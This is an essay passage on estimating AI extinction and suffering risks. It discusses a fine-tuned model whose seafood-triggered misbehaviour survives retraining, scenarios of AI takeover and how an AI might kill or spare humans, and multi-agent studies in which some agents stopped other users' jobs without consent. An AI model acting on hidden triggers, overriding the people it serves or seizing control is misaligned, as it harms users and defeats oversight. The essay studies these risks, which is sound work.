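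Evans also warned that the usual remedies can hide misalignment instead of removing it. His team fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included poisonous ingredients. The model generally behaved well, and if a user asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing. But if the user mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Retraining and inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Models that seemed almost entirely aligned often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original training.

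Few safety tests would mention the sea, so they could miss malicious behavior triggered by it. When retraining brings a model's score down to nearly zero, we should therefore lower our estimate of how often it will behave maliciously, but not to nearly zero. The success of retraining is better evidence against a lasting wish to harm than against a hidden trigger. If the model had wanted people to suffer and had planned around that wish, we wouldn't expect a few minutes of training on secure code to work so well.

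### Whether personas will last

Persona researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledge that today's models may be a poor guide to an AI powerful enough to cause astronomical suffering. A perfectly rational AI would act on its goals and beliefs, whatever character it started with. If some traits help with almost any goal, enough training might produce those traits in every AI and eliminate the others. Advanced AIs might also have personas so alien that our ideas about cruel or kind people wouldn't apply to them.

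The researchers reply that current personas resemble human characters, and that even alien personas probably wouldn't make the approach useless. A colleague of theirs adds that no real AI can calculate everything, so it has to rely on habits and on predictions of its own future behavior. Something like a persona may therefore persist even in an AI that tries to maximize a goal. The researchers describe their work as a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, and say they don't know of anything else they could study now that is much more likely to apply to those systems.

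This is a good reason to study personas, since research can be worthwhile even if the bet will probably fail, but it gives only weak support for expecting powerful AI to have them. The reward-seeking models are also a reason to worry that the bet will fail, because they come from a kind of training that developers increasingly use. Evans thinks most of sophisticated models' behavior works through personas, but he suspects that the drive for reward may not be fully part of the assistant's character.

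According to Macé and colleagues, early spite would matter if the rough motives an AI picks up early in training later harden into a stable goal that it protects. A brief period of cruelty at the wrong time could then have permanent effects. But the final goal may instead depend mainly on what the whole of training rewards and on which goals are easiest for the AI to learn. In that case, early spite would have no lasting effect, and competitive training would be a greater worry. They don't know which account is closer to the truth, or whether anyone could reliably make a misaligned AI less spiteful.

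Someone unsure whether powerful AI will inherit personas like today's can include that doubt in the estimate. Suppose they put the chance at 20%, and that the experiments justify raising the malicious share from 1% to 5% only if AI inherits such personas. The overall share then rises to 1.8%. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, the probability of astronomical suffering rises from 0.0012 to 0.0020, an increase of about two thirds, and the probability of extinction falls by less than half of one percent.

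## What happens after humans lose control

An experiment can show whether a model cheats on a test, breaks into a computer or picks up a cruel persona, but not what an AI would do with the world once nobody could stop it. Estimates of extinction and of astronomical suffering both need a probability that an AI would cause that outcome after humans lose control, and this probability comes mostly from argument.

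### Would an AI that took over kill everyone?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that an indifferent AI would take the resources we need to live. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, replied that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but that the chance is closer to 50% than to 99%. He mainly argues that the AI would give up very little by sparing us. An AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and avoiding this might delay it by about a month. Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain the AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on goals they hardly care about. So even a faint preference for keeping humans alive, or for being rid of them,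 could decide whether the AI kills us.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research turns this into numbers in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He gives an 85% chance that an AI in control would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares a little or because somebody else, such as aliens it expects to meet, would pay it to. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or is racing other AIs. After some adjustments, he estimates the chance of extinction given takeover as follows:

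- The AI's industrial expansion kills everyone (15%).
- The AI actively wants humans dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them (4%).
- The AI kills everyone in order to win or keep power (5%).

That makes roughly 25%. He also expects about half of all people to die on average, counting the takeovers that some people survive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doesn't think a superintelligence would spare us just because it could easily do so. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he points out that leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would deprive the AI of about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. This shows that being able to give something up easily isn't a motive for doing so. But refusing to give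 a stranger $77 is different from killing the stranger to save $77, which most billionaires presumably wouldn't do.

A better objection from one of Greenblatt's critics is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy only peaches, rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. An AI that cared a little about the Earth might likewise prefer the extra galaxy it could reach by not waiting for us. Greenblatt replies that he means caring enough to accept small losses, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would share this human trait.

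Another critic expects a takeover to kill either almost everyone or relatively few people, with an average of about 89%. The critic argues that humans would fight back if the oceans started to boil, so the AI would have to either lose or kill almost everyone. Fatal airliner accidents show a similar pattern, since about half kill everyone on board and few kill around half the passengers.

Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 20% would put the chance of extinction by this route at 5% if they accepted Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone, and at 19% if they thought that chance was 95%. Current findings of misalignment hardly help to choose between these estimates. The evidence that AI systems learn distorted versions of the intended goals may slightly favor survival, because people feature heavily in what the systems learn from.

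But survival could be grim. A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the post thinks that if an AI still had some concern for humans after a takeover, that concern would nearly always be garbled. For example, the AI might run crude simulated people who say "amazing work!!!" around the clock. Greenblatt accepts that leftovers from training could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably far better than one an AI had designed for suffering. Evidence of garbled concern could therefore lower the estimated chance of extinction and raise that of suffering.

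### Can digital minds suffer?

An AI that killed every human and animal could still cause astronomical suffering, but only if something it built could suffer. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) describes two main positions on whether machines can be conscious. *Substrate neutrality* is the view that a mind can run on silicon as well as on living cells. *Biological essentialism* is the view that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness needs processes such as metabolism.

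People often argue for substrate neutrality by imagining that someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would behave normally throughout, and it's hard to say when their experience would stop. A biological essentialist can answer that no chip does everything a living cell does, so the replacement may be impossible in practice.

Surveys give very different impressions of what experts think:

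- Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 specialists about computer systems with subjective experience. The median answers were a 90% chance that such systems are possible and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one, with a 20% chance of this by 2030 and 50% by 2050.
- A 2024 survey covered 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), the median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 were 25% to 30%.
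- Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers got 247 responses from people they recruited through two consciousness conferences. Only 6% said that some current AI systems are conscious, and 39% said that some future ones will be, as *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) recounts.

The last result looks much more skeptical than the first, but its question had no option for people who weren't sure, so the other 61% may not all think conscious AI is impossible. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. All three surveys asked about experience in general, and a system might see colors without ever feeling pain, so the probability that digital minds can suffer should be somewhat lower than the probability that they can have experiences.

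### Would there be enough of them?

Digital minds could multiply much faster than people, since anyone with enough computers can copy a program. They might also run faster. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, describes how a digital mind could fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours.

The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed expected digital minds to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. That is about an eighth of humanity's capacity, far below the scale of an s-risk, and it includes the capacity to be happy. About 20% of the participants who answered expected digital minds to have negative welfare overall, but this doesn't mean there is a 20% chance of astronomical suffering. The question was about the first ten years of digital minds, which participants mostly expected companies to produce, and not about a takeover.

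After a takeover, the number of minds that can suffer would depend on whether the AI had a use for them, as simulations or as workers, and surveys can provide little evidence about that.

Whether computers can suffer has nothing to do with whether AI is misaligned. If you halve the probability that they can, you halve the risk of digital suffering under both a misaligned AI and an obedient one, so the update factor for digital suffering stays the same. But if you become certain that they can't, the remaining risk is mainly that animals will suffer because people take farms and wildlife into space. An AI that killed all animals would prevent that, so evidence of misalignment would then probably make astronomical suffering less likely.

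People's beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious also matter, as long as people are in charge. Fernandez and colleagues rate a society that wrongly believes its AI systems aren't conscious as the worst of their four scenarios, because it would have no reason to stop hurting them. If an AI indifferent to suffering were in charge, it wouldn't stop hurting them even if it correctly identified them as conscious.

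### How rational AIs could end up at war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational rivals should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they might fight anyway, and two of his reasons, private information and the inability to commit to a deal, could apply to AI systems.

Suppose two AIs want the same 100 star systems. A war would ruin 20 of them and leave the other 80 to the winner. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 from a war, so both would do better to split the systems equally.

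**Private information.** Now suppose there's a one in five chance that A has a secret weapon, with which it would win 90% of the time. With the weapon, A can expect 72 systems from a war and will refuse a smaller offer. A could announce that it has the weapon, but it might say that anyway, and a demonstration could teach B how to defend itself. B has two sensible options:

1. It can offer A 73 systems. A accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and B keeps 27.
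2. It can offer A 41. Four times out of five A has no weapon and accepts, so B keeps 59. Otherwise they fight, and B can expect only 8. B's average is about 49.

B makes the low offer, and there is a one in five chance of war. If A has the weapon, both sides would have been better off splitting the systems 75 to 25.

**Inability to commit.** This time neither side has secrets, but A is growing faster and will soon be able to win 90% of the time. It could then demand at least 72 systems, leaving B with 28 at most. B can expect 40 if it fights today. A would happily promise B 45 systems forever, but nothing would make A keep the promise, so B attacks.

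Advanced AIs might handle both problems better than governments do. They could perhaps inspect each other's code, or jointly build a new AI to enforce their agreement. But an AI that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, and its rival can bind itself never to give in. If each does so before learning what the other has done, the first AI carries out the threat even though neither wanted that. If the threat was to create suffering, the result could be astronomical suffering.

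Conflict between AIs could also cause extinction. Christiano considers it the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner hardly affects the total resources AIs get, but it can affect which AI gets them, so an AI at war might not spare us even if doing so meant giving up very little. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. If Christiano is right, evidence that AIs fight each other should raise our estimates of both extinction and astronomical suffering.

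### What experiments with groups of agents show

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when the agents could message each other and 7% when they could not.

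Much of the problem was passivity. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some other models were more aggressive. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This is a little worrying because training on group results might reward the interference.

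Agents can fail to cooperate even when they share goals and aren't hostile, because agents that reason in the same way tend to make the same choice even when they need to make different ones. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, groups completed an average of 6.00. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent in a group a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine got the same number.

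These studies show that agents which each serve someone reasonably well can leave everyone worse off, but they show very little about war or threats. The agents in *Worse Together* had ordinary requests that left room for compromise, and none of them could destroy a rival or bind itself to a threat. Adding a team leader also helped a lot, but two AIs fighting over a galaxy may have no leader. The blackmail experiments did involve threats, but against a person. A more relevant test would hide two agents' strengths from each other, give them a way to fight that harms both and a way to make binding commitments, and then count how often they fought or carried out a threat.

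### What the published estimates measure

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Before the event, its self-selected audience at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question. The 2023 survey also asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example. A future full of suffering would also fit that description, so we can't tell from the answers which of the two the researchers had in mind.

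Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Christiano's warnings of November 2026 concern takeover. In a lecture that Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he described AI systems that "call the shots" and that nobody can stop. He called this "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was speaking as a private citizen.

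| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No time limit |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
| Christiano | About 10% | Takeover | Within one year |
| Christiano | About 50% | Takeover | Within three years, at full speed |
| Greenblatt | About 25% | Extinction | If misaligned AI takes over |
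| Center on Long-Term Risk | "Much less likely" than extinction | The worst s-risks | None given |

Estimates that look far apart can be compatible. If the chance of takeover is 50% and the chance of extinction given takeover is 25%, the chance of extinction is 12.5%, which is close to Hubinger's figure. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he would consider the takeover a disaster even if everyone lived.

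Very few people have estimated the risk of astronomical suffering. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk gives no number, and the forum guess of 1 in 30,000 covers only a sign flip. The surveys of digital minds provide some evidence about whether computers could suffer, and Christiano's figures provide some about takeover. Multiplying the two doesn't give the risk of astronomical suffering, because we would still need the probability that an AI in control would make enough minds suffer, which the surveys didn't cover.

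### Why one figure for "doom" isn't enough

People often give a single probability of "doom", which may mean extinction, takeover or any terrible future. Suppose two people say 20%, but one thinks astronomical suffering would occur in one in ten thousand of those futures and the other thinks one in twenty. Their probabilities of doom with astronomical suffering are then 0.002% and 1%, a five-hundredfold difference. If "doom" means only that AI has escaped control, the figure also leaves out suffering that people cause with obedient AI.

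Technical terms can be ambiguous too. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean extinction by AI, and he remarks that putting the chance of it at 30% within five years isn't an extreme view in some circles. If "x-risk" is read in Bostrom's broader sense of existential risk, the 30% could include futures without extinction.

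Even "extinction" can be ambiguous. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them, without their consent, in a way they would consider at least as bad as death. If an AI did this to everyone, the result would count as extinction under his definition, although billions of people might still be alive and suffering.
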